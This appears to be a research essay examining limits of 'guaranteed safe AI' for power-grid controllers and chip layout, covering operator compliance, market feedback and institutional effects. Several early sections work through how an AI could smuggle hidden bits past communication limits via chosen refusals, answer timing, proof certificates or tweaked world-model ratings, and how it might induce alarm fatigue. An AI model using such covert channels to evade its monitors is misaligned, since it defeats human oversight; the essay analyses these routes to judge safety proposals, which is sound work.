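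It is unclear whether anyone ran the experiment. It would naturally have belonged in the machine-learning strand that ARIA dropped a month before Dalrymple's target date, but ARIA didn't mention the experiment when explaining that decision.

### A bit every five minutes

Ammann's limit of one bit applies to each answer. A controller that answers every five minutes gives 105,120 answers a year, so it could send up to that many bits, which is about 13 kilobytes or roughly 2,000 words of English. Its daily total could reach 288 bits, far above the limit of perhaps 2 bits a day that Dalrymple has suggested for hidden communication.

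The AI would have to decline about half the time to send that much, and operators would notice. If it declined once in 1,000 answers and chose when to do so, it could send only about 1,200 bits a year. A strict quota of 10 refusals a year would reduce this to about 145 bits, which is within Dalrymple's limit. However, an honest AI would sometimes need to exceed the quota because it couldn't find a proof in time.

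Refusing is also an action with physical effects. When the AI refuses, the backup controller takes over, so the AI can choose when the handover happens. It might refuse only during a heatwave, when the grid has the least spare capacity. The safety proof therefore has to cover a handover at any moment.

Timing can carry more information than the answer. If the AI may reply at any second within a five-minute interval, the choice of second can carry 8.2 bits. In *Side-channels* (2022), Dalrymple warned that timing information travels as far as a computer's outputs do, and that an attacker inside a computation might influence whether it finishes. Releasing every answer on a fixed schedule removes the choice of second, leaving only the choice of whether an answer is ready. Dalrymple also noted that computers give off sound and magnetic fields, and that distance is the best defence, though an imperfect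 one.

The AI could also hide a message in the proof certificate, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs. The checker could delete the certificate after reading it, but that would conflict with one of the main benefits Ammann claims for guaranteed safe AI, that people who don't trust each other can audit the guarantee independently. She mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone confirm that a statement is true without seeing its proof. These could help here if a trusted program produced them instead of the AI.

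A hidden message matters only if something can read it, such as an accomplice, malicious software on the grid or another copy of the AI. An AI that deliberately chooses a layout that will overheat doesn't need a reader, so searching outputs for secret codes would catch only some of the harm.

How much an AI can do with a few bits also depends on what it knows. *Side-channels* argues that developers could keep an AI ignorant of human psychology or virology by training it only on data that reveals nothing about them, and by running it with no clock, network access or source of randomness. Dalrymple's best example is an AI that learned Go by playing against itself. Random memory errors are one possible leak, but they are extremely rare. He cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020,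 took 1 to 3 million device-hours. At those rates, the whole run would have less than a tenth of one error on average.

A commenter replied that a program might use Rowhammer as an improvised clock by counting the memory accesses needed to flip a bit. The larger difficulty is that a grid controller needs information about the real grid to be useful. The general-purpose models that ARIA now counts on are also trained on enormous collections of human writing, so they likely contain a lot of information about people and Rowhammer.

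### When the only valid answer does harm

Limiting an AI's choice limits what it can steer, but the one valid answer may still have a large effect. Suppose the cheapest dispatch loads a transformer to 99 per cent of its rating every evening, and the world model leaves out the fact that the transformer's insulation is damp. The transformer may fail even though the AI has no bad intentions and can't choose another dispatch. The distance d between the model and reality is the same as if ordinary software had found the answer. The dispatch will also affect prices and the habits of the people who run the grid, whatever the AI's intentions.

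The proposal therefore reduces the harm from an AI's search for weak points and leaves accidental harm to be measured in other ways. The proposal would help on a grid with a long record of similar dispatches, because engineers could learn more from the record about an AI that couldn't pick unusual outputs on purpose.

Uniqueness also depends on how the problem is written. Changing a line's rating in the model from 500 megawatts to 490 can change which dispatch is cheapest, so whoever sets the ratings has some control over the answer. AI would help human experts write the world model, although Ammann opposes fully automating that work because a misaligned AI could introduce errors. A model of a national grid contains thousands of ratings, costs and limits. If an AI could shift each of 1,000 of them slightly up or down without an auditor objecting, it would have 1,000 bits of choice before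 the verifier checked any dispatch.

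## Operators who act on the outputs

Limiting an AI's choices does not constrain the people who act on them. Some set-points go straight to a generator, but most AI systems in control rooms give a recommendation that an engineer accepts, delays or overrides. A proof that treats the recommendation as already carried out does not model the engineer's decision.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools to reach a control room. GridOptions offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded part of the network and leaves full control with them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) surveys newer tools that use AI agents. One, GAIA, evaluates safety but leaves the final decision to human dispatchers. Others, such as GridMind and X-GridAgent, turn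 plain-language requests into power-flow and contingency studies and call conventional solvers to do the calculations.

A solver can check the numbers in a recommendation, but not how an operator will understand the text around them. Tools like these therefore reintroduce natural language, which was Ammann's reason for excluding chatbots.

### Accepting, delaying and overriding a plan

Suppose a line has tripped and its neighbour is carrying 115 per cent of its rating, which it can withstand for 15 minutes. An AI recommends opening a breaker and then reducing output at a power station. The plan takes 8 minutes, and its safety proof assumes that the operator starts within 5. If the operator phones a neighbouring control room first and starts after 9 minutes, the line returns to its rating 2 minutes too late. If the operator opens the breaker but postpones the reduction in output, a third line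 may overload, even though the whole plan was safe.

Engineers can cover much of this with a nondeterministic model that lets the operator start at any time within the 15 minutes, carry out any of the steps and skip the rest. A plan with 10 steps has 1,024 possible subsets, or about 9.9 million if the order can vary too, and a computer can check them all. Many plans would still pass in ordinary conditions, so the model isn't too permissive to be useful.

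But in one of those subsets, the operator does nothing. In the example, doing nothing overloads the line, so no plan can pass. The method therefore works only when the grid would be safe without the advice. In an emergency, the proof has to assume that the operator will act, and engineers need evidence about how often that happens.

### How pilots respond to collision advisories

The best evidence comes from aviation. Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. Between 15 and 35 seconds before a predicted collision, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains that the logic assumes a fixed response, in which the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of the strength of gravity until the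 aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

With 25 seconds left, a pilot in level flight who responds this way climbs or descends about 460 feet. Each extra second of delay reduces that by 25 feet, so a pilot who waits 10 seconds moves about 335 feet. In Kuchar and Drumm's worked example, the required separation is 400 feet.

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, compared this assumption with a year of radar records from the busiest part of European airspace. They could classify pilots' responses to 1,032 of the 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. Under the industry's strict guidance, pilots had followed 38 per cent of these correctly after 8 seconds. In 24 per cent the response was too weak, and in 34 per cent the aircraft was moving in the direction opposite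 to the one advised.

Many of those "opposite" responses came from aircraft that were climbing or descending quickly and had not yet levelled off. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore used a second method, which allowed for a 5-second pilot reaction time and realistic acceleration. With this method, 55 per cent of pilots were following the advisory after 8 seconds, and only 1 per cent were doing the opposite.

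Other sources give different figures. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries. For *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) tested airline pilots in a simulator with busy traffic arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgement.

| Evidence | What it measures | Not followed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| SKYbrary | Pilots' own reports over five years | About 11% of advisories |
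| Pritchett and Fleming | Full compliance in a simulator | 32% of runs |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, with reaction time | Radar, after 8 seconds | 45% of advisories |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, strict guidance | Radar, after 8 seconds | 62% of advisories |

An engineer could put any of these numbers into a world model as the chance that a pilot doesn't comply. Compliance also varies widely between situations. Under the more generous method, pilots followed 40 per cent of climb advisories when the aircraft was already climbing, but only 9 per cent when it was flying level, a figure based on just 22 cases. The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound needs an ε that holds in every situation, so an average compliance rate isn't enough.

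Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can still take some comfort from aviation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet transport aircraft at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. TCAS is only one reason for the drop. About two-thirds of the advisories in the radar study told pilots to level off, and TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is quickly approaching its assigned altitude, where it is due to level off anyway. The assumption about pilots is often wrong, so d is large, but the probability of a collision is still very small.

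This works partly because air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS matters only when they fail. In the few close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski could examine, pilots' responses seemed to matter much more. Aircraft with a descend advisory passed an average of 407 feet from the other aircraft when the pilot followed it (four cases) and 60 feet when the pilot did the opposite (two cases).

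If the logic modeled pilots more cautiously and allowed for 10 seconds of delay, it would have to issue advisories earlier, and more of them would be unnecessary. Kuchar and Drumm warn that false alarms can lead pilots to distrust the system and ignore it. Similarly, a grid verifier that allowed for very slow operators could issue too many early warnings, and operators might then respond to them more slowly.

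### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing courses. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. A few seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided near Überlingen about 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

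The advisories were correct. The two aircraft's systems had coordinated with each other, and the aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had complied. The logic modeled two aircraft and two standard pilots, but no controller. The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised. According to the German accident investigators, he was covering two workstations alone while technicians worked on the radar and telephone systems. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone.

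The Boeing's crew followed their recommendation, as the system's designers had assumed, and that put their aircraft on a collision course with the Tupolev. Verified recommendations can therefore become dangerous when one person follows them and another doesn't. Grid operators face a similar risk when two control rooms share a plan. If one reduces generation and the other doesn't make the matching increase, the grid is short of power.

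The accident also had a precedent in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. Nearly two decades later, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, called the EUROCONTROL compliance figures alarming and in line with earlier studies.

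### Attention when nothing seems wrong

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force found in its 2004 final report that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had stopped working soon after 2:14 pm without the operators noticing. By 3:42 three high-voltage lines had sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies phoned about signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the first warnings because their own screens showed no alarms.

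FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not tell the control room. At the regional coordinator, an analyst fixing a fault had turned off the automatic trigger for the software that estimates the grid's state and forgotten to turn it back on. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the cascade.

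The operators treated the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy. That inference was usually sensible, and an AI that is almost always right would make it more tempting. An AI that made a recommendation every five minutes would produce 144 in a 12-hour shift, and checking each for two minutes would take nearly five hours. If one recommendation in 10,000 were wrong, an operator who worked 150 shifts a year would see about two errors a year. Few people would keep checking carefully under those conditions, so a human approval step may add much less safety than it appears to.

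### Skill after years of good advice

Operators may also lose the ability to work without the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using an AI tool in some procedures. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, and the result may not apply to grid operators. Still, it shows that routine AI use could change how people work without it.

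Most experiments on AI advice last hours or days, which is too short to detect this. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes ways to design studies of longer exposure. Its review includes work on control rooms, radiology and teams that supervise drones.

Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, note that experienced operators have little time to mentor newcomers, and propose an AI assistant that could help train them. Trainees could then explore how the grid behaves without mastering each simulation tool, which would probably help them learn the modelled grid faster. But an operator is a useful check on a world model only if they know things that the model leaves out, such as which substation floods or which relay malfunctions in cold weather. Someone who learned the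 grid mainly from simulations may miss the same things as the AI.

### A designer who edits around a placement

A chip designer who receives an AI's placement can accept, delay or override it. If the designer moves one memory block closer to the logic that reads from it, the certificate for the original layout doesn't cover the new one. Any proof that the original was unique would no longer limit what goes to the factory.

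However, engineers run the sign-off checks again on a chip designer's edited layout before anyone makes the chip, whereas a grid operator's action takes effect at once. Repeating the checks removes most of the direct risk from overriding the AI.

The remaining risk comes partly from edits that pass the checks. Moving the block might speed up one signal but slow down 40 others. If they all still arrive on time, the layout passes, but with less slack to absorb delays that the model omits. Engineers can also waive a reported design-rule violation that they judge harmless, and they may judge less carefully after dozens of AI layouts have worked. We seem to have no study of chip designers like the radar study, although design software could record every edit and waiver.

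### Can anyone model the operator's mind?

Ammann had written that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that might be able to model and exploit human psychology. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, someone who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, asked Ammann how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The commenter strongly expected the approach to fail at this, unless supporters simply meant that nobody should build such AI systems, or that people should use them only where they can prove an answer both correct and unique. In the second case, the commenter wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work would be left.

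One way to limit an AI's influence on operators is to restrict the form of its messages. Dalrymple's example is robots that install solar panels and talk to people only through a highly structured script. TCAS has only 16 kinds of advisory and a message that the conflict is over, so each message carries about 4 bits. Nobody worries that TCAS will manipulate pilots, which suggests that a strict format works well against persuasion. But pilots still often respond late, weakly or not at all, and at Überlingen a crew received a clear advisory and acted on a different instruction. A structured script doesn't limit what else an operator hears or believes.

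An AI that runs a grid can also affect operators without sending them a message. If it kept a voltage just above an alarm threshold, the alarm would sound all shift, and operators might mute it. A commenter on Ammann's post who suggested a limit on bits noted that the physical environment also affects people's minds, and that engineers would have to verify that environment's safety separately.

A limit on communication, such as Ammann's one bit per answer, has a similar weakness. Alarm fatigue can occur even if the AI has no choice of answer, since the only valid dispatch might be the one that keeps the alarm ringing. Limits also have to depend on time because, as Ammann pointed out, 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 spread over a year. A tight limit can also block useful advice. Naming 10 breakers out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, so a cap of a few bits a day would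 rule out such a plan unless the AI could prove that it was the only valid one.

Supporters can also propose automating the operator's response. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly TCAS advisories, and its *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents this as a remedy for poor compliance. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, automatic responses made full compliance more common, but compliance became much worse for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. A training programme also helped, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

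Removing the operator eliminates late, partial and mistaken responses, but also removes someone who can notice what the model leaves out. Kuchar and Drumm explain that TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that answers its signals. Some gliders and ultralights carry none, but a pilot can see them. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, the most common reason for not following an advisory, accounting for 45 per cent of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it. Some of those decisions were probably right. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots also ignored many advisories at high altitude, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time, so sightings can't explain all of the non-compliance.

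Whether to keep the operator depends on how often they cause harm and how often they prevent it. In the earlier toy grid, operator mistakes have about a 2.4 per cent chance of cutting off the town each year. Suppose an omitted variable would also cause an outage once in 20 years if nobody intervened, and the operator notices in time in 60 per cent of cases. The operator then has a 3 per cent chance of preventing an outage each year, slightly higher than their chance of causing one. If years of reliable automation reduce the share they notice to 30 per cent, that chance falls to 1.5 per cent, and the town would be safer without them. Engineers can estimate the mistakes from logs, but they have much less evidence about the outages that an attentive person would prevent.

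### When individual decisions average out

Ammann's approach needs operators' decisions to average out, and whether they do depends on how those decisions combine to cause harm. If 50 local control rooms each adjust voltages slightly late, some delays will offset others, and a model can use the typical total. The Überlingen collision depended on one crew's decision within about half a minute, so it made no difference that thousands of other crews behaved well that night. Data from many crews can help estimate how often such a decision goes wrong, but can't prevent a particular error.

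Averaging also fails when people make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose each of the 50 control rooms has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring a particular warning. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 10 ignore it is about 1 in 14 billion. Now suppose they all use the same AI tool, and in 1 case out of 1,000 it words the warning so badly that everyone misreads it. That chance is then at least 1 in 1,000. The shared tool makes this joint failure about 14 million times more likely, even though each operator may be as reliable as before.

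## Markets and institutions that respond to the outputs

Factory managers, battery owners and traders respond to a grid controller indirectly, through electricity prices, which depend on its dispatch. Utility boards and regulators respond to its record, for example when they decide how much backup the grid needs. These responses change the demand, bids and reserves that the controller has to work with later. A proof about the next five minutes usually takes all of these as given.

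### How a dispatch sets a price

Operators of wholesale electricity markets find the cheapest generation that meets demand and set the price in each place at the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011, *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*). Prices differ between places when a transmission line is at capacity.

In the earlier example of two power stations supplying 300 megawatts, the next megawatt-hour costs £40 from either one, so the price is £40. Suppose the customers are near station B, one line brings them power from station A, and the controller limits this line to 150 megawatts to keep a wider margin. Station B then has to produce the other 150 megawatts. The price rises to £45 for the customers and falls to £35 next to station A.

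Home batteries and smart thermostats can react to such a change within minutes, and generators can revise their bids the next day. Investors take years to respond, but a lasting gap of £10 gives them a reason to build batteries or a power station near the customers. Each of these reactions changes the flows on the lines.

### When a price response grows

A reaction to a price changes the next price, so a small disturbance can feed back into later prices. Suppose demand in the same example rises by 10 megawatts, which raises the price by 50 pence. If customers cut 10 megawatts for every extra pound, demand in the next interval falls to 5 megawatts below its usual level. The price then drops, and demand rises to 2.5 megawatts above the usual level. Each round reverses the deviation and multiplies its size by a factor k, which here is 0.5. After five rounds, about 3 per cent of the original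 deviation is left.

If customers cut 22 megawatts for every extra pound, k is 1.1 and the deviation grows by 10% each round. After twenty rounds it is 67 megawatts, 6.7 times its original size and more than a fifth of all demand. If prices update every five minutes, this takes 100 minutes.

In this example k is the customers' response divided by the generators' response, since generators supply 20 more megawatts for each extra pound. Roozbehani and colleagues proved a more general result for a market where the operator expects demand in the next interval to match demand in the last one, and customers react to the wholesale price. They showed that the market settles down if the customers' elasticity is below the generators' at every price. Elasticity here is the percentage change in the quantity bought or supplied when the price changes by 1 per cent. A market that doesn't meet this condition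 can still be stable, as in one of their examples, where the ratio of the customers' elasticity to the generators' reaches 2 at some prices.

They also proved an upper limit on volatility that is proportional to 1/(1 − k), where k is the highest ratio of the two elasticities. Engineers could use the same formula to include the loop in a world model. If outside disturbances add at most 10 megawatts in each interval, the total deviation in the simple example stays below 20 megawatts at k = 0.5 and below 100 at k = 0.9. A verifier could then require the dispatch to be safe for any demand in that range, but no finite range is wide enough when k is 1 or above.

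Price responses therefore don't rule out a guarantee, but engineers need a reliable upper limit on k, which changes with the state of the grid. If the cheap stations are full and each extra megawatt from the remaining plant raises the price by £1, customers who cut only 1.1 megawatts per pound bring k to 1.1. A controller that saves money by running with less spare capacity could raise k in this way, even though each of its dispatches stays within every line limit.

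The evidence that this would happen on a real grid is still weak. Roozbehani and colleagues simulated a day of five-minute prices in a market with an average demand of about 4 gigawatts. In their most extreme case, nearly all demand responded to the price, and prices were 51 times as volatile as when customers ignored them. In a milder case, demand was 2.3 times as volatile. But their model has no congested lines or generator limits, and they conclude that exposing a small share of customers to real-time prices would not severely destabilise a grid. In the example above, k = 1.1 also requires a 1 per cent price rise to cut demand by almost 3 per cent, which is far more than households usually manage. Batteries and automatic car charging could bring the response closer to that, because software can react to a price much faster than a family can.

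Better forecasting may not solve the problem. Roozbehani and colleagues tried forecasts that combine demand from several past intervals, and these could not stabilise the market from every starting point once the ratio of elasticities exceeded about 1.05. An AI that predicted how customers would react to its own prices might do better, but its world model would have to include the customers.

### Hourly schedules and the evening of 10 January 2019

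Markets disturb the grid in another way that is well measured in Europe. Companies trade electricity in blocks of 15 minutes to an hour, and each company has to deliver the right amount of energy over the whole block. They therefore tend to change their output as late and as fast as they can, close to the hour. Demand changes smoothly, so generation is too high or too low for several minutes.

According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), grid frequency can swing by up to 0.2 hertz around these schedule changes, and each disturbance usually lasts 15 to 20 minutes. Continental Europe has more than 2,500 such disturbances a year, compared with fewer than 100 large outages. Schedule changes caused about 85 per cent of all deviations above 0.075 hertz in the two years before the report.

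Most of these deviations are harmless, but they use reserves that the grid keeps for other purposes. Operators hold 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve in case two large power stations fail together. Such a failure would lower the frequency by up to 0.125 hertz. If a schedule change has already lowered the frequency by more than 0.075 hertz, the same failure would take it below 49.8 hertz, the limit that ENTSO-E wants to protect.

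On 9 January 2019, a communication line between a substation in Austria and one in Germany failed. The controller that balances part of the German grid kept receiving the last reading from four cross-border lines, an export of 723 megawatts. Over the next day, German wind output fell from 34 gigawatts to 4, and the actual flow reversed to an import of up to 330 megawatts. The controller treated its area as balanced when it was short by up to about 1,000 megawatts, and the frequency across the continent fell by as much as 0.06 hertz.

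Just after 9 pm on 10 January, an ordinary schedule change pushed the frequency down much further, to 49.808 hertz, the largest deviation since 2006. France automatically cut about 1,700 megawatts of industrial demand, under contracts that allow this, and the frequency recovered. The frozen reading accounts for about a third of the drop, and the schedule change for most of the rest. Engineers did not find the frozen reading until the following morning, 44 hours after the failure.

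ENTSO-E (2019) stated in a summary that "security of power supply was never endangered". Nobody lost power unwillingly, but according to the full report, almost all of the fast reserve was in use at that moment, and operators could not have absorbed another large disturbance without cutting off more customers.

This case is only an analogy, because it involved neither AI nor a formally verified controller. The German controller responded correctly to the readings it received, so a proof that assumed correct readings would not have helped, but a runtime monitor might have. The controller compared two input values, but they agreed because both came from the same frozen reading. Another system in the same control centre had correct readings from other substations, and engineers found the fault by comparing the two systems. An automatic comparison could have raised the alarm long before the evening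 of 10 January.

A monitor of that kind would not have flagged the schedule change, because generators were following their schedules. A proof that the grid is safe at 8.30 pm and 9.30 pm could still miss the danger at 9.02, unless the specification also limits how fast output may change between blocks. This omission would be easy to repair in a world model, but repairing it on the real grid has taken longer because companies in many countries would have to trade differently. ENTSO-E and the electricity industry studied the problem in 2011 and 2012. Germany introduced 15-minute trading in 2012, and Italy introduced rules for gradual changes in output. Frequency deviations became less common between 2013 and 2016, partly because of mild weather, and then grew again. In winter 2018–19 they exceeded 0.1 hertz every day.

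Small errors can also combine with schedule changes, as the frozen reading did. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* explains that a long deviation is usually too small to threaten the grid by itself, but can threaten it when combined with a large outage or a schedule change. Continental Europe missed its 2023 frequency quality target, which ENTSO-E attributes to long-lasting deviations.

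### Bidding against the dispatcher

Traders can also profit by predicting what a dispatcher will do. In much of Europe, a whole country or region has one wholesale price, even if its lines can't carry all the power sold. The operator then pays some power stations on one side of a full line to reduce output and some on the other side to increase it.

Suppose the national price is £50 a megawatt-hour and the wind farms in the north have already sold all the power that the line to the south can carry. A northern gas power station, whose fuel costs £60 a megawatt-hour, would normally stay off. But it offers 100 megawatts at £45 and sells them at £50. The line can't carry this extra power, so the operator asks for northern bids to reduce output. The gas station offers to buy its 100 megawatts back at £20, and the operator accepts because the wind farms would demand money to stop. The gas station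 earns £30 a megawatt-hour, or £3,000 an hour, without burning any fuel. The operator also has to buy 100 megawatts in the south to replace that power. If these cost £80 a megawatt-hour, customers pay a net £6,000 an hour to solve a problem that the gas station's first offer created.

Regulators have found several real schemes that exploited a dispatcher's rules:

- During the California electricity crisis of 2000–01, Enron collected payments for relieving congestion by scheduling power in a circle, which relieved none.
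- In 2013 JPMorgan's energy-trading arm agreed to pay $410 million after the US energy regulator accused it of manipulative bidding in California and the Midwest. Its bids led the market operators to run its power stations at rates far above the market price.
- In 2023 SSE, a British energy company, agreed to pay £9.78 million after Ofgem found that it had obtained excessive payments for reducing output at its Foyers hydroelectric station in Scotland when lines were congested.

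A verified dispatcher could meet its specification under all of these schemes. The gas station's bid is one of the inputs, and the dispatcher responds by keeping the line within its limit. Most of the harm is financial, and a specification about flows and voltages doesn't cover financial harm. The bidding threatens supply only if it creates more congestion than the operator can relieve. If ten stations copied the gas station, the operator would need 1,000 megawatts of replacement power in the south, and on a cold evening it might not find that much.

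These cases also show that companies, like AIs, can search a model for weak points. A company with a team of traders or its own AI can test thousands of bidding patterns against a dispatcher whose rules it knows. Fixed rules and unique answers stop the dispatcher from hiding its choices, but they make this testing easier because traders can predict what the dispatcher will do. Choosing randomly between equally cheap plans would make prediction harder but would also cause the problems described earlier.

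### Reserves, rules and copied designs

Institutions respond to a controller's reputation as well as its prices. Suppose a new controller reduces the yearly chance of a serious disturbance from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The utility then retires some of its backup plants to save money, which raises the chance that a disturbance ends in a blackout from 5 per cent to 25 per cent. The yearly risk of a blackout therefore stays at 0.5 per cent.

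Cutting reserves can be sensible. Lion Hirth and Inka Ziegenhagen reported in 2015 that German grid operators reduced their balancing reserves by 15 per cent while the country's wind and solar capacity tripled. They attribute much of the reduction to better forecasts and closer cooperation between operators. The cut is riskier when the 2 per cent figure the utility relies on leaves out part of the danger. If omitted variables make the true chance of a disturbance 4 per cent, the cut doubles the old risk of a blackout. With the old reserves, the grid would still have been safer than before, despite the same modelling error.

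The clearest example of regulators relaxing a rule comes from flood protection, though it is only an analogy for electricity. In the United States, people who buy a home in an area with at least a 1 per cent yearly chance of flooding generally need flood insurance to get a federally backed mortgage. The requirement ends behind a levee that the Federal Emergency Management Agency has accredited against a flood of that size. But the chance of a larger flood during a 30-year mortgage is about 26 per cent. Uninsured families would bear the damage, and the accreditation may have encouraged builders to put more houses there. The accreditation can be correct about the levee and still increase the losses from a larger flood.

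Copying is dangerous when every copy reacts in the same way. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect whenever the grid frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. This was harmless when there were few installations, but by about 2011 there were so many that a small rise in frequency on a sunny day could have disconnected far more than the 3,000 megawatts that Europe's fast reserves cover. Germany had to order changes to several hundred thousand installations. No such mass disconnection happened. On 24 January 2019 a schedule change raised the frequency to 50.173 hertz, close to the old threshold, but this was at 6 am in winter, when the panels were producing nothing.

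Guaranteed safe AI could lead to copying similar to that of the 50.2 hertz rule, although no AI wrote that rule. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists the reuse of world models and specifications as a benefit of the approach, because it spreads their cost over many AI systems. Reuse would make careful verification affordable for small utilities, but it would also copy any omission to every utility that used the same model, and their backup controllers might all take over at the same moment.

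In her 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann asks whether institutions can absorb the technology "without losing the channels through which humans currently keep those institutions broadly aligned" with human interests. She presents this as an open question for researchers. One strand of her programme covers it, along with the question of whose preferences should decide an acceptable level of risk.

A utility is accountable partly because its decisions pass through people. Dispatchers can refuse an instruction, engineers can warn a regulator, and the regulator's staff can question both. Ammann hopes institutions will rely on verified outputs, for example when a regulator accepts a company's safety case. This would save time and could make the evidence much clearer. But a regulator that accepted certificates for ten years might stop employing people who know which variables a world model omits. A certificate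 shows that a dispatch keeps the lines within their ratings, but not whether residents agreed to those ratings. We have no documented case of a regulator losing its expertise because of verified AI, since no grid yet runs on it.

### From a better layout to faster AI

A chip layout affects the world beyond the chip because people buy computing. If a new layout lets a processor do the same work with less electricity, computing gets cheaper and AI companies can run more experiments. Some of those experiments may produce a better layout program, which then designs more efficient chips.

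Google already runs a version of this loop. It uses AlphaChip's layouts in processors that train its AI models. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, had found a faster way to do part of Gemini's training, shortening the total training time by 1 per cent.

The effect of one layout is probably small. Suppose a layout makes computing 2 per cent cheaper, a company spends the saving on more computing, and 10 per cent more computing speeds up its research by 3 per cent. The layout then speeds up research by about 0.6 per cent, or roughly two days a year. If each gain leads to a further gain k times as large, the total is the first gain multiplied by 1/(1 − k). If k is 0.5, the total saving is about four days a year. If k is above 1, the gains would keep growing until something else, such as electricity or the time needed to build factories, limited them.

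Whether this counts as residual influence or as the intended benefit depends on which harms people want to prevent. The company wanted cheaper computing, so the effect is neither hidden nor accidental. But the engineers who checked the layout modelled timing, heat and wiring, and did not include the AI industry in their world model. If the specification covers only faulty chips, nobody should expect the proof to cover faster AI development. But if the aim is to prevent harm from advanced AI in general, the effect matters, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

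Ordinary layout software and human designers also produce better chips each year, so the AI's share of the effect comes only from the difference between its layout and the one they would have made.

Ammann's thesis suggests a formal way to make such comparisons. A specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual", which is what would have happened if the AI had not acted. This works well for an optional action, such as releasing a new chip. It is less useful for a grid, which always needs a dispatch, so almost any controller would look good compared with doing nothing. Whether the AI passes can also depend on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a large blackout is nearly 100 per cent with no controller, 0.4 per cent with good ordinary software and 0.5 per cent with the AI. The AI would pass if the baseline were doing nothing but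 fail if it were the ordinary software.

### Three replies from supporters

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that effects through markets and institutions are slow, that any good controller would cause them, and that they are matters for ordinary policy. Each reply is convincing for some cases and weak for others.

| Effect | How fast it acts | Would equally good ordinary software cause it? | What policy can do |
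|---|---|---|---|
| Customers overreact to prices | Minutes | Yes | Limit how many customers pay real-time prices, or how quickly those prices change |
| Generators jump at the hour | Minutes, every day | Yes; it happens already | Shorten trading blocks and require gradual changes |
| Companies bid around congestion | Hours to days | Yes, if they can predict it | Fines and licence conditions |
| Utilities cut reserves | Months to years | Yes, if they trust it as much | Set minimum reserves |
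| Many utilities copy one design | Years to spread, seconds to fail | Yes | Require varied settings |
| Better chips speed up AI | Years | Partly | Little agreed policy |

The reply about speed is strongest for reserves, because a regulator can review a utility's plans many times before the last backup plant closes. It does not apply to price responses and hourly schedules, which take effect within minutes. It can also mislead when a problem builds slowly. The German solar rule took years to become dangerous, but once enough panels followed it, they could all have disconnected within seconds.

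In most of the table's cases, any good controller would have the same effect. Hourly schedule changes disturb the European grid without any AI, and traders exploited dispatch rules long before anyone proposed to prove things about them, so it would be a mistake to blame AI for these problems. But a blackout does a hospital the same harm even if a conventional program would also have caused it. The comparison with other controllers can therefore show that an AI is no worse than the alternative, but not that its unmodeled influence is small.

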